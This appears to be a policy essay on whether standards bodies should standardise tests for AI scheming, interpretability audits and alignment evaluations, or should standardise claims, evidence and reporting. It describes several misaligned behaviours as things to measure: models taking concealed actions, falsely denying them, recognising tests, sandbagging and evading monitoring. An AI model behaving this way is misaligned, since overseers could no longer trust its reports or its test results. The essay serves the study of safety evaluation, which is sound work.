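NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations among government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, along with a list of open questions. But the groundwork is slow even for topics in the top tier. In 2024 NIST cited a forthcoming report, AI 200-2, as part of the research that made testing ready for standardisation. The first public draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), came out two years later. It offers organisations a way to design their own assessments instead of prescribing a single test. In May 2026 Jesse Dunietz, an author of the 2024 plan, said the standards community had "barely" got a grasp of how to evaluate older, predictive AI systems, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges,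 NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

### What "ready" means for a measurement method

A mature measurement method begins with a defined quantity, such as the percentage of runs in which a model takes a concealed action.

The method also needs construct validity, meaning that the test measures what people take it to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, gives the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy at answering math problems, while people cite the score as evidence of mathematical reasoning. A scheming test would have a similar problem if the model concealed its actions only because it took the situation for fiction.

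NIST had listed ways of demonstrating construct validity among the parts of testing that were ready, but Keller and colleagues list how to develop it as an open question. These positions are partly compatible, because a committee could standardise the questions evaluators must answer about validity before anyone knows whether a particular test would pass. Keller and colleagues also leave open when information from inside a model, such as its "hidden activations", can make measurements more reliable than its outputs alone, whereas anyone relying on an interpretability audit assumes that it can.

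ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of a series known as ISO 5725, covers the statistical side. ISO divides accuracy into trueness, which is how close the average of many results comes to the true or accepted value, and precision, which is how close the results come to one another. Precision has two extremes. Repeatability is the agreement between results when everything that could influence them stays the same, as when one laboratory repeats a test within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement when some or all of those influences change, as they do between laboratories. ISO's basic model splits each result into three parts:

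result = m + B + e

Here m is the general average for the item under test, B is the amount by which a laboratory tends to differ from that average, and e is the random error in a given test. Repeatability depends only on e, while reproducibility depends on both B and e.

Suppose two laboratories each test the same model three times, with 3,000 runs in each test. One finds concealed actions in 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.2% of runs, and the other in 5.7%, 6.0% and 6.3%. The standard deviation within each laboratory is only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, so either set of results would look reliable by itself. Including the difference between the laboratories raises the standard deviation to about 2.8 points, roughly ten times as much. If the limit were 4%, the model would pass at the first laboratory and fail at the second.

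An interlaboratory trial would expose this problem, but estimating its size would take more than two laboratories. Unlike with steel bars, two laboratories can run identical software on identical copies of an AI model, and their results will then agree closely even if the software tests nothing worthwhile. A useful trial would have to vary something that should not affect the results, perhaps by having each laboratory build its own test situations from the same written specification.

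Trueness is harder to establish because it requires a reference value. ISO accepts a value from scientific theory, from the experimental work of a national or international organisation, or from a collaborative experiment. If none of these is available, it accepts the average of a specified set of measurements. Nobody can derive a commercial model's scheming rate from theory. If the laboratories relied on their own average, it could be wrong even if their results agreed, for example because the model recognised every version of the test.

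ISO limits the standard to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. A percentage calculated from thousands of runs is close enough to such a value for the same reasoning to be useful. A mechanistic account of how a model reached an answer is not a number, so a committee would need another way to decide whether two auditors' accounts agree.

### The argument and its support

The argument for waiting has four premises and a conclusion:

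- A requirement to use a test is worth having only if independent assessors would get similar results and the results reflect the property of interest.
- Nobody has yet shown this for interpretability audits, scheming assessments or alignment evaluations.
- A requirement without this support can do harm, because developers can pass a poor test and gain credit for it, and because it discourages them from using better methods.
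- Waiting does less harm, since laboratories can continue to use and improve the methods without a standard.
- Committees should therefore keep the methods out of standards until researchers have validated them.

Standards practitioners have supported, in general, waiting until methods are validated. *Standardization Readiness* (2024), a discussion paper from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), has a checklist for deciding whether to begin a standard. The checklist includes whether people agree on which properties to measure, and whether the measurement science exists, is proven and is accessible. ANSI warns that a poorly executed standards process can "entrench inferior technologies". This seems a real danger for interpretability, because a laboratory that had built its compliance work around one technique would have little reason to pay for a better one.

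The claim that nobody has validated the methods is empirical, and it could become false for one method while remaining true of the others. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the claim, arguing that AI evaluation as a whole has yet to mature into a science. They expect a science to have theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and generalise beyond the test, and a habit of refining both over time. They contrast this with rapidly building benchmarks that become much less useful within months. They also cite a finding that, by December 2023, less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with the systems.

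Weidinger and colleagues do not ask standards bodies to wait, however, and some of their evidence counts against waiting. They describe how institutions in other industries helped make evaluation more thorough by supplying standards, shared tools and infrastructure. They credit much of the improvement in US car safety to a testing agency that enforced government standards while the idea of a "crashworthy" car was still changing. They also point out that early thermometers gave divergent readings, and that efforts to calibrate them led to a better understanding of temperature. People had to use and compare imperfect instruments to improve them. But comparing thermometers did not require making their use mandatory, so the history supports common procedures more clearly than it supports early requirements.

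The premise that waiting does little harm is the weakest of the four. NIST warned that a standard is not useful if it arrives after the technology has moved on, and that by then established companies may have built up infrastructure and power that prevent its acceptance. It also thought existing standards processes might struggle to keep up with AI. Laboratories can improve their methods without a standard, but they have less reason to make their results comparable with competitors' results. An interlaboratory trial also needs an agreed procedure, which a committee that waited would not supply, although a research consortium could.

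### Requirements only, or any mention at all?

The conclusion that committees should keep the methods "out of standards" could mean that no standard should require them, or that no document from a standards body should discuss them. The premises support the first, narrower claim well. They give less support to the second, because a developer cannot pass or fail a description of a scheming test, so describing a poor test avoids most of the harm of requiring it.

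NIST takes a narrower position, counting guidelines and consensus on informative documents such as Technical Reports as part of the groundwork that comes before a standard. It also recommends such documents to ease the conflict between timeliness and rigour, since they are less prescriptive and committees can finish them faster. NIST took the same approach with the appendix in the outline for the testing draft, where it included methods it considered immature and planned to state their limitations.

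ANSI's discussions in 2024 also made readiness depend on the type of document. In *Standardization Readiness and its Application*, a presentation by a NIST official, Allocca (2024) asks whether a technology is mature enough for the proposed standard or related document, and whether that document would be normative or informative. One of her test cases is a proposal to define metrics for quantum technologies. The assessment rated the science as ready for many of the metrics but not for others, and favoured starting at once on a normative document to define the metrics, as a step towards neutral test methods. A committee could treat scheming the same way and agree on what counts as a concealed action before it tries to specify a test.

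ANSI's *Draft Notional Phases of Standards Readiness*, prepared for two brainstorming sessions, sets out a similar sequence. A technology is "premature" when it has too few stakeholders, or too little consistency, for anyone to evaluate its design and performance. An exploratory phase of collaborative research and benchmarking follows, and then a planning phase for working on terminology and identifying gaps. Drafting starts only after that. Interpretability and scheming research probably belong in the exploratory phase, since groups already collaborate and compare results. The next step on ANSI's scale would be to work on shared terms.

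The history of TS 6254 also supports the narrower version. ISO/IEC published that specification 14 months after NIST had put explainability techniques in its bottom tier. A low ranking evidently need not prevent a useful descriptive document, though NIST may still have been right about the science.

Excluding informative text as well would require a premise beyond the immaturity of the methods, most plausibly that customers, courts or regulators will come to treat a description as an obligation. A more modest objection is that informative documents take up experts' time and may lead nowhere. NIST noted that not all of SC 42's Technical Reports had led directly to standards that people could put into operation. As of June 2024, only three of the subcommittee's 28 published projects and four of its 33 projects in progress focused on measurement. A committee with few measurement specialists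 might reasonably prefer to leave them free to run trials.

Even the narrower version needs a way to decide when to stop waiting. NIST applied its criteria qualitatively and acknowledged that the standards community still had to work out how to evaluate readiness rigorously. A committee that chose to wait could record in advance the conditions for moving ahead. For scheming assessments, it might ask for a trial in which several laboratories build their own situations from one specification, a stated limit on how far their results may differ, and evidence that the results predict what models do outside the test. If it registered the subject as a preliminary work item, the 24-month limit would make it revisit those conditions. Without a written record, a delegation that disliked the methods for another reason, such as their cost, could keep calling them immature however much the evidence improved.

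## The case for publishing early, non-binding guidance

While a committee waits for validated methods, developers keep releasing models and choose for themselves how to test them. An International Standard can take three years or more, and a leading developer usually releases several models in that time. According to NIST, people who advised the agency on AI standards repeatedly said that standards must come quickly, to meet urgent needs and prevent fragmentation, but without losing rigour. Supporters of early guidance think a committee can start by publishing a non-binding document.

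Supporters of early, non-binding guidance expect it to give laboratories a common vocabulary, bring disagreements into the open, point researchers to the gaps and prepare for later requirements. Suppose two laboratories study the same 1,000 runs of a model. In 12 runs the model falsely denies something it did, and in another 30 it leaves an awkward fact out of its report. One laboratory counts only the denials and publishes a rate of 1.2%, while the other counts both and publishes 4.2%. Readers would think the laboratories had observed different behaviour, when only their definitions differed. A Technical Report could define denials and omissions separately, without the committee first having to decide whether an omission counts as scheming. Laboratories that adopted its terms would then publish comparable figures.

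### What evaluators and safety organisations have asked for

Apollo Research, a start-up that tests advanced models for deception, argued in detail for early guidance in its response to NIST's December 2023 request for information. It warned that without independent guidance now, the standard for evaluations "could be set too low". Existing approaches such as quality management focus on known risks. Apollo doubted that they would be thorough enough for advanced general-purpose models, whose evaluators also have to look for unknown risks.

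Apollo wanted standards for these models to start as voluntary, with a review perhaps every year to take account of new science. For evaluations, it proposed starting with agreement and guidance and eventually moving to standards. Its initial list of subjects covers the goals and object of an evaluation, the responsibilities of each party, evaluators' access to the model, their duty to keep it secure, and how they document results. None of these is a test for deception, although Apollo specialises in such tests. It evidently thought that people could usefully agree on the arrangements around the tests first.

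Apollo acknowledged that the tests have limits. If an evaluator finds no deception, it is hard to know whether the model is non-deceptive or the experiment was flawed. It was also unclear how much a result on persuasion reveals about deception, although the two are closely related. Apollo recommended that evaluations include interpretability methods "as they improve", because it is hard to verify what causes a behaviour by testing outputs alone. This is qualified support for including interpretability in guidance, but it would not justify the audit requirement that the delegation first proposed.

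Some of Apollo's advice could go into guidance before anyone agrees on a pass mark. Apollo distinguishes red-teaming, which aims to show that a model can do something, from benchmarking, which estimates how often the model does it. If an assessor tries 200 set-ups and the model lies in one, she has shown that it can lie in that situation, but not that it lies 0.5% of the time in ordinary use. Apollo also recommends averaging results over several phrasings of a prompt, since small changes in wording can have a surprisingly large effect.

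In its deception experiment, Apollo gave the model a "scratchpad" to reason in. The researchers worried that the scratchpad might lead the model to play a deceptive character, so they repeated the experiment without one and revised their interpretation. A laboratory new to this work might not think of that check, but a committee could describe it in a page of guidance.

Apollo has a commercial interest in independent evaluation becoming normal practice. It also asked for a system to accredit evaluators, which could favour established ones. However, its admissions that current tests are weak run against that interest, which makes them more credible.

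Other safety organisations have taken part in these consultations. GovAI, a research organisation, recommended that NIST draw on a UK government paper about emerging safety practices for advanced AI. NIST received 57 comments on its draft standards plan in June 2024, from groups with very different interests. The commenters included Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and the research organisation RAND. Taking part does not show which side of this question an organisation is on.

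Industry has also asked for guidance, though on different subjects. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models in NIST's planned standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The Forum compared these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Tests for that program are fairly easy to specify because its inputs, outputs and risks are well understood, whereas a general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody listed in advance.

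The Forum suggested that the appendix draw on its own technical reports, which use its member companies' expertise and cover subjects such as capability and third-party assessments. Its letter focuses on dangerous capabilities, for example in biology and cybersecurity, and does not discuss scheming. The Forum's offer complicates Apollo's argument about a low bar, because if a committee publishes early, the most complete material available may come from the developers. The guidance could then set the bar at what they already do.

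### A standing taskforce

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024), a working paper from RAND and the think tank Interface, proposed a permanent body to keep guidance up to date. The EU's AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that present systemic risk, but no standards existed for the quality of those evaluations. The taskforce would consist of independent experts and sit within the institutions the Act created. It would publish standards and update them, for instance, every twelve months or when someone raised a well-founded alert.

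Paskov and colleagues wanted these standards to promote four qualities, which are easiest to understand if applied to a scheming test:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the test situation itself. A rate from ten runs might lack it, because chance could account for the result.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. It includes construct validity.
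- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability means that other organisations can run the test on their own equipment.

Without waiting for an ideal test, an evaluator can justify her sample size, record how the test situation differs from real use, and share her code securely. Paskov and colleagues illustrated external validity with Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which measured whether the model complied with harmful requests. Meta did not account for users removing the safeguards through further training, which they can do cheaply, so the results were a poor guide to the risk in practice.

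The list also shows why shared vocabulary matters. A developer using Paskov and colleagues' definition could correctly call its scheming test reproducible because rerunning the code gave the same rate. ISO calls this only repeatability, and an assessor using ISO's definition of reproducibility would expect results obtained under different conditions. A committee could resolve this confusion now by agreeing on definitions, without further research on scheming.

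The taskforce's documents would not be consensus standards, because its members would decide the text without a standards body's ballots. Paskov and colleagues noted that CEN and CENELEC or ISO could do the work, but they preferred the AI Act's institutions, partly because those institutions have regulatory ties to providers. The taskforce would probably also be faster, since the ballots and comment periods in ISO/IEC's full procedure would take up most of a twelve-month cycle, not counting drafting time.

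Paskov and colleagues also explained how their proposal could backfire. Extra procedures might deter new evaluators or discourage existing ones from trying new methods. Standards might also create a "false sense of security" and draw attention away from better ways of managing risk. They thought rigid standards could be harmful in a field that changes this quickly, so their case for publishing depends on regular revision.

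### What delay has meant in Europe

Supporters of early guidance can use dates from the EU's experience with the AI Act to show the drawbacks of waiting. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025 |
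| June 2025 | After they miss that deadline, the Commission updates the request and sets a new one of August 2025, which they also miss |
| August 2025 | The Act's rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| Mid-2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards are late |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management for AI providers |
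| December 2027 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment |
| August 2028 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

The first standard came 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline, and the other requested standards are still in development. The first one deals with quality management, on which other industries have decades of experience, so a standard on scheming would presumably take longer.

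General-purpose models are the more relevant case because researchers test them for scheming. Their providers have had legal duties since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for these models. It refers providers to a Code of Practice, which it describes as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, although the code cannot give them the presumption of conformity. The EU has therefore already used guidance from outside the consensus system to fill a gap in standards, much as supporters of early publication recommend.

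These dates suggest that committees are slow, but they are weaker evidence that early guidance would have made them faster. Legislators can also respond to missing standards by changing the timetable, as they did in 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Guidance on additional tests would hardly address that complaint.

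CEN and CENELEC have already handed their most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, and a new document on scheming might need some of the same people. Faster drafting by fewer people can also make the work harder for outsiders to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how these standards are developed. Publishing drafts early could help if the public can comment before the experts settle the text.

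### Faster routes already in use

NIST's zero drafts are the clearest attempt to connect early drafting with the consensus system. NIST intends to submit its testing draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft as a project and SC 42 accepts it, the normal ISO/IEC procedure begins, and NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor. A zero draft is therefore a proposal that SC 42 could rewrite or turn down.

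CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance for automated benchmarks, according to the US government news site ExecutiveGov. Because this is agency guidance, CAISI can revise it without a vote by national bodies. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, worked in the same way on guidance about the misuse of advanced models and was seeking comments on an updated draft in January 2025, according to Justia's collection of official notices, *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025).

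Evaluators have also written documents and software for one another. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, published the Task Standard, a common format for test tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) released Inspect, a program for running and scoring evaluations. Paskov and colleagues regard such tools as a starting point for portability. A laboratory that receives a scheming test in a common format can run it with little extra work, but the format does not ensure that the test measures scheming.

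| Route | Who decides the text | Subject | Is it a consensus standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST zero drafts | NIST, after public input | Documentation of models and data, and a framework for testing | No, but a standards body could develop one from them |
| CAISI's AI 800-2 | CAISI, after public comment | Automated benchmarks | No |
| METR's Task Standard | METR | A format for test tasks | No, despite its name |
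| Frontier Model Forum reports | The Forum, with its member companies | Managing severe risks from advanced models | No |
| Proposed EU taskforce | The taskforce's members | The quality of evaluations | No |

All these routes are quicker than a consensus standard, mainly because one organisation decides the text. For the same reason, publication is not evidence that other laboratories agree with the text. A committee that wanted to use METR's format or CAISI's advice would still have to find out whether its members accepted it.

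### Does early guidance speed up agreement?

Nobody yet knows whether zero drafts save time. Dunietz, who leads the pilot, presents this in his slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, as something NIST still hopes to find out. The pilot's documentation draft is further along than its testing draft. This difference could have many causes, but it fits the suspicion that early drafting goes fastest on subjects where people already largely agree.

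Apollo and Paskov et al. both argue that guidance would help evaluators, but neither gives an example of early guidance leading researchers to agree sooner on a disputed method. Apollo's closest comparison is the EQUATOR network, which publishes guidelines for reporting medical research. Doctors can disagree about a treatment and still agree that a trial report should state how many patients dropped out. Apollo suggested that NIST set similar minimum reporting requirements for AI evaluations. A laboratory would have to disclose, for example, how many prompts it tried and whether the model had a scratchpad, so that others could see why its results differed from theirs.

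This comparison supports early agreement on reporting much better than early agreement on methods. NIST describes the planned appendix to its testing standard as a "necessarily incomplete catalog" of methods in common use, and ISO/IEC took a similar approach to explainability in TS 6254. A catalogue can help someone design a test, but if a committee lists ten scheming tests without comparing them, a developer can choose the easiest and point out that it appears in an ISO document.

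The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, made a related criticism of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance. Because the framework does not say which risks are intolerable, a developer can follow it without meaningfully reducing a substantial risk, as long as it documents the risk and decides that it is acceptable. The Institute wanted NIST to add guidance on unacceptable risks, not to withhold guidance. For a scheming test, however, that would mean setting a threshold, which is the part of the test researchers are currently least able to supply.

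Recording a disagreement can still be useful if the committee presents it as a question that an experiment could answer, rather than saying only that "practices vary". For example, the committee could note that laboratories differ over whether to give the model a scratchpad, explain why a scratchpad might distort the result, and describe how to run the same test with and without one. Within a year or two, laboratories that tried this could have enough results to show how much the choice matters.

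A committee may also reach agreement too easily. NIST warns that evaluators who simplify a concept may get more reliable results but learn less about the system, which makes the test less valid. Two assessors can agree more easily on how often a model falsely denies deleting a file than on whether a long, accurate report buries the one fact that matters. If early guidance focuses on denials because they are easy to count, laboratories might all adopt a test that misses subtler deception.

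NIST's proposed vocabulary could reduce this risk. It reserves "testing" for measuring a specified characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure, and treats testing as one form of "evaluation". Under these definitions, many scheming assessments are evaluations but not yet tests. A committee could call them evaluations to avoid implying that two assessors who follow the same description will get the same result.

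Early guidance is therefore likely to speed up agreement on terms and reporting, which depends little on whether a particular test works. Agreement on which test to use, or on a pass mark, depends on experimental results, and guidance can encourage researchers to run the experiments but cannot replace the results.

### The conditions supporters attach

Supporters want regular reviews, but neither Apollo nor Paskov and colleagues proposed automatic expiry. Automatic expiry would be stricter, because a busy committee can confirm an old text at a review without changing it. A committee wanting an expiry date could publish a PAS, but its six-year limit is long given how quickly models change. The committee could instead set a one-year stability date and state in the text which findings would lead it to withdraw a method.

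NIST states each method's limitations in its appendix and wants reports to explain what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they made particular choices. CAISI applied this principle to its own guidance, acknowledging that "automated benchmark evaluations cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" (quoted in The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, 2026). Paskov and colleagues would go further and have their taskforce identify the kinds of evaluation for which standards do not improve safety.

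NIST's planned entries do not include a formal maturity grade, but a committee could add one. The lowest grade might mean that only one laboratory has used the method, a middle grade that independent laboratories have obtained similar results, and the highest that the results have predicted behaviour outside the test. The committee could then specify the grade an interpretability technique needed before it appeared in a recommendation, which would give Apollo's phrase "as they improve" a definite meaning for interpretability.

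Evaluators also have to keep some details of their tests secret. Apollo argues that red-teaming works only if developers do not know the methods in advance, since they might otherwise train a model to pass without fixing the underlying problem. Paskov and colleagues similarly want assurance that developers have not used test methods or data to build a system. If an annex printed complete scheming scenarios, they could stop working as tests, because later models might be trained on the text. The committee could instead publish instructions for constructing scenarios, and assessors could keep the ones they write private.

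Finally, Apollo doubted that companies would follow voluntary guidance without some reward, and mentioned access to government contracts and a presumption of conformity as possibilities. But such rewards would also go to developers that passed a poor test. A committee that expected governments to offer them would therefore need nearly as much confidence in a method as it would to require it.

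## The case for standardising claims and evidence instead of methods

A committee that trusts none of the available tests could require each developer to state what it claims about its model, what it tested, how it ran the tests and how uncertain the results are. The developer would choose the methods, and an assessor would judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The delegation's audit clause might become: "For each claim about concealed actions, the provider shall record the claim, the evaluations that support it, their results with a measure of uncertainty, and the assumptions on which the claim depends."

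An assessor can check such a record, so the clause would satisfy the ISO/IEC rule that requirements be verifiable. If a laboratory replaced its scheming test with a better one, it would also only have to update its record, and the committee would not have to change the standard.

Developers' results would be less comparable, because each developer would use its own test. The committee would also have to present the clause as a duty to keep records, since a request for performance data would again require an agreed test.

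Bisconti and Galisai argue for something close to this approach in European AI standards. Most other supporters have written about regulation, audits or scientific papers, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to standards.

### How an assurance case works

Such a record is usually organised as an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that manages files for businesses.

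The developer starts with a claim: "When managing a customer's files, the model takes concealed actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks." The claim specifies a property, a context and a limit. "The model is honest" would be too vague to refute.

Next comes the argument, which explains why the evidence should persuade anyone. The developer argues that the rate is low in tests, that it stays low in real work, and that the model does not behave well merely because it recognises the tests. Each step needs its own evidence:

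- In 3,000 runs with invented companies, the model took no concealed actions. With 95% confidence, this rules out a rate above about 0.1% in those situations.
- In a trial with real customers, the developer compared the model's reports with system logs for 10,000 tasks and found three concealed actions. This puts the upper limit at about 0.08%.
- Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger when the model described its situation as a test. They suppressed the pattern, repeated 1,000 of the runs and again found no concealed actions. The same technique had exposed seven of ten models that they had deliberately trained to behave well only under test.

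The developer then states its assumptions that the logs are complete, that the trial customers resemble later ones, and that suppressing the internal pattern stops the model from recognising tests. The last is probably the hardest to justify, since the released model might recognise tests differently from the ten models the researchers trained.

Finally, an assessor challenges the case. She might delete a file herself to see whether the log records it, or ask how many internal patterns the researchers tried before they reported this one. She can also check how well the claim is supported without each piece of evidence. The tests and the customer trial would still support it without the interpretability result, but only the trial gives direct evidence about real work.

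The original audit clause would have made the interpretability finding a requirement for every model. In the assurance case, the finding supports one step of the argument, and the assessor can see how much of the argument depends on it.

### Evidence in place of a mechanistic proof

Bisconti and Galisai consider assurance cases suitable for AI because, for many systems, nobody can give a mechanistic explanation that engineers accept as proof of safety. They do not name a technique that fell short or explain what would count as proof. Engineers likely reject these explanations because they rarely support predictions about untested behaviour. An engineer who knows the properties of steel can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, but someone with a partial account of a model's circuits can rarely make a comparable prediction. In their view, the evidence has to come from empirical tests,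 statistics and structured arguments. A developer could still offer an interpretability finding as supporting evidence, but not as the whole proof.

Bisconti and Galisai would also redefine reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". They propose this because a language model can give different outputs when run twice on the same input. Laboratories can often prevent that by fixing the random seed, hardware and software versions, but those conditions may not resemble the ones customers use.

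A laboratory would first hold all conditions fixed and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions as they vary in real use, such as the hardware or the wording of the prompt, and report how much the result changed. Suppose a model takes concealed actions in 0.4% of runs at baseline, and in between 0.3% and 0.6% across five variations. If the declared tolerance is 0.3 percentage points, the result is stable even though no two transcripts match. If one harmless change of wording raises the rate to 4%, the result is unstable, even if the laboratory can repeat each run exactly.

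This definition suits scheming assessments because they produce rates, and it is closer to ISO's idea of reproducibility than to Paskov and colleagues'. But a stable rate can be wrong if the model recognises every variation as a test.

Under this proposal, general standards would set out families of tests and the structure of the evidence, and a second layer of standards for particular sectors would decide how much error is tolerable. A rate of concealed actions that a shop might accept in its chatbot could be unacceptable in a hospital. If nobody knows the right threshold, standards would require developers to release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. Providers would also publish a list of the functions and interactions they have not yet tested, with a schedule for testing them.

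The scheme proposed by Bisconti and Galisai is not ready to use. Assessors need a template and a shared vocabulary before they can follow an assurance case and challenge it, and Bisconti and Galisai expect that developing these will take time and repeated trials across many products and sectors. A committee that preferred claims and evidence because the methods were immature would still have to improve the procedure for judging claims.

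### Declaring the assumptions

A developer has more reason to keep the list of assumptions short than any other part of its case. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

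In tests of dangerous capabilities, evaluators cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they design a safer "proxy" task and infer that a model that fails the proxy could not carry out the attack. The inference holds only if the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, if nobody can succeed at the attack without being able to do the proxy task, and if the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Predicting the abilities of future models requires seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

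Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify the first three assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can find out what a criminal group knows and could attempt. They were much more doubtful when the danger is a model causing harm by itself, which is the danger scheming assessments deal with. Such a model might notice an opportunity that people had missed, reach its goal by a route that does not need the proxy skill, or underperform on purpose.

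Under the paper's proposal, a developer that cannot justify its assumptions could not draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. The developer of the file-managing model could still report that it saw no concealed actions in 3,000 runs, but it could not claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for customers. The paper also suggests that regulation could halt development if the justifications were inadequate. A voluntary standard has no power to do that, but a committee could adopt just the rule about conclusions.

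If applied strictly, that rule would prevent developers from making many safety claims about scheming. Developers could also avoid the rule by making no claims, because a clause that begins "For each claim" would not apply to them. The committee would therefore have to list the subjects that every provider must address, and accept "we have no adequate evidence on this" as a conforming answer.

### What a developer would have to report

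Several groups have worked out in detail what such a record should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to, and what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out
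- how the evaluators built and graded the test
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to bring out its full ability
- the results, with uncertainty, the number of runs and any alternative conditions
- how people perform on the same test, or another comparison if a human one makes no sense
- what the developer concluded, what would prove it wrong, and who disagreed

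A report earns one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting it partly. To reduce subjective scoring, McCaslin and colleagues had five people apply a late draft of the criteria to two published reports and then clarified the wording. A developer may leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, that vouches for them in the report.

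The score covers only the reporting. The paper acknowledges that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet every criterion as long as readers can see the flaws. A committee could therefore adopt such a checklist without deciding which biology test is best, but it could not treat a high score as a sign that a model is safe.

McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward. Much of it would also apply to scheming assessments, where the number of scenarios, the model version, a sample transcript and the level of agreement between graders are just as relevant. The criterion on alternative conditions would cover the difference between runs with and without a scratchpad. A human baseline would be less useful, because how often office workers hide deleted files is a poor guide to the risk from a model. The developer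 could instead compare its model with an earlier one, or with one that researchers had trained to scheme.

The criterion for ruling out danger is the hardest to transfer from biology tests to scheming tests. A model that does badly on an easy biology test probably lacks the knowledge, if it tried, but a model could pass a scheming test either because it does not scheme or because it recognised the test. A version for scheming would need extra items, such as what the model stood to gain from concealment, whether its reasoning mentioned a test, and how graders distinguished a false report from an honest mistake. The paper also warns that the current criteria are not sufficient for red-teaming, which many scheming assessments resemble.

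*Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes a way to record the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card records who the evaluators were, how much access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work, along with their justifications, assumptions and limitations. The paper scores 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the organisation had selected and paid the evaluators. None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date.

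The sample was small and the scale coarse, and developers may have improved since. Still, most of the missing information could have been reported without any scientific advance. A laboratory knows who paid its evaluators and how many weeks they had, even if it does not know whether its scheming test is valid. A committee could require disclosure of such facts now. Only two of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined called for disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources.

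Secrecy creates a different problem, because readers cannot check evidence they cannot see. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting the strength of a claim to who can check the evidence. Authors submitting papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would list each safety claim, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure. A test would give a claim full support if anyone could rerun it from public materials, and strong but qualified support if confidential reviewers had examined the materials. If no outsider could examine them, authors could mention the result as context but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold.

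Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" a claim. A standard could use the same rule for scheming tests, since evaluators have good reason to keep their scenarios private. But confidential review needs people and secure facilities, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with at most five papers per conference cycle.

### How closely the assessor looked

Readers of an assurance case also need to know how much the assessor relied on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. Its readiness dates are estimates from January 2026, and all but the first depend on new investment.

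| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, mostly through an ordinary interface | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment by the company | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months with partial access to internals, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
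| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models, including comprehensive interpretability research | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
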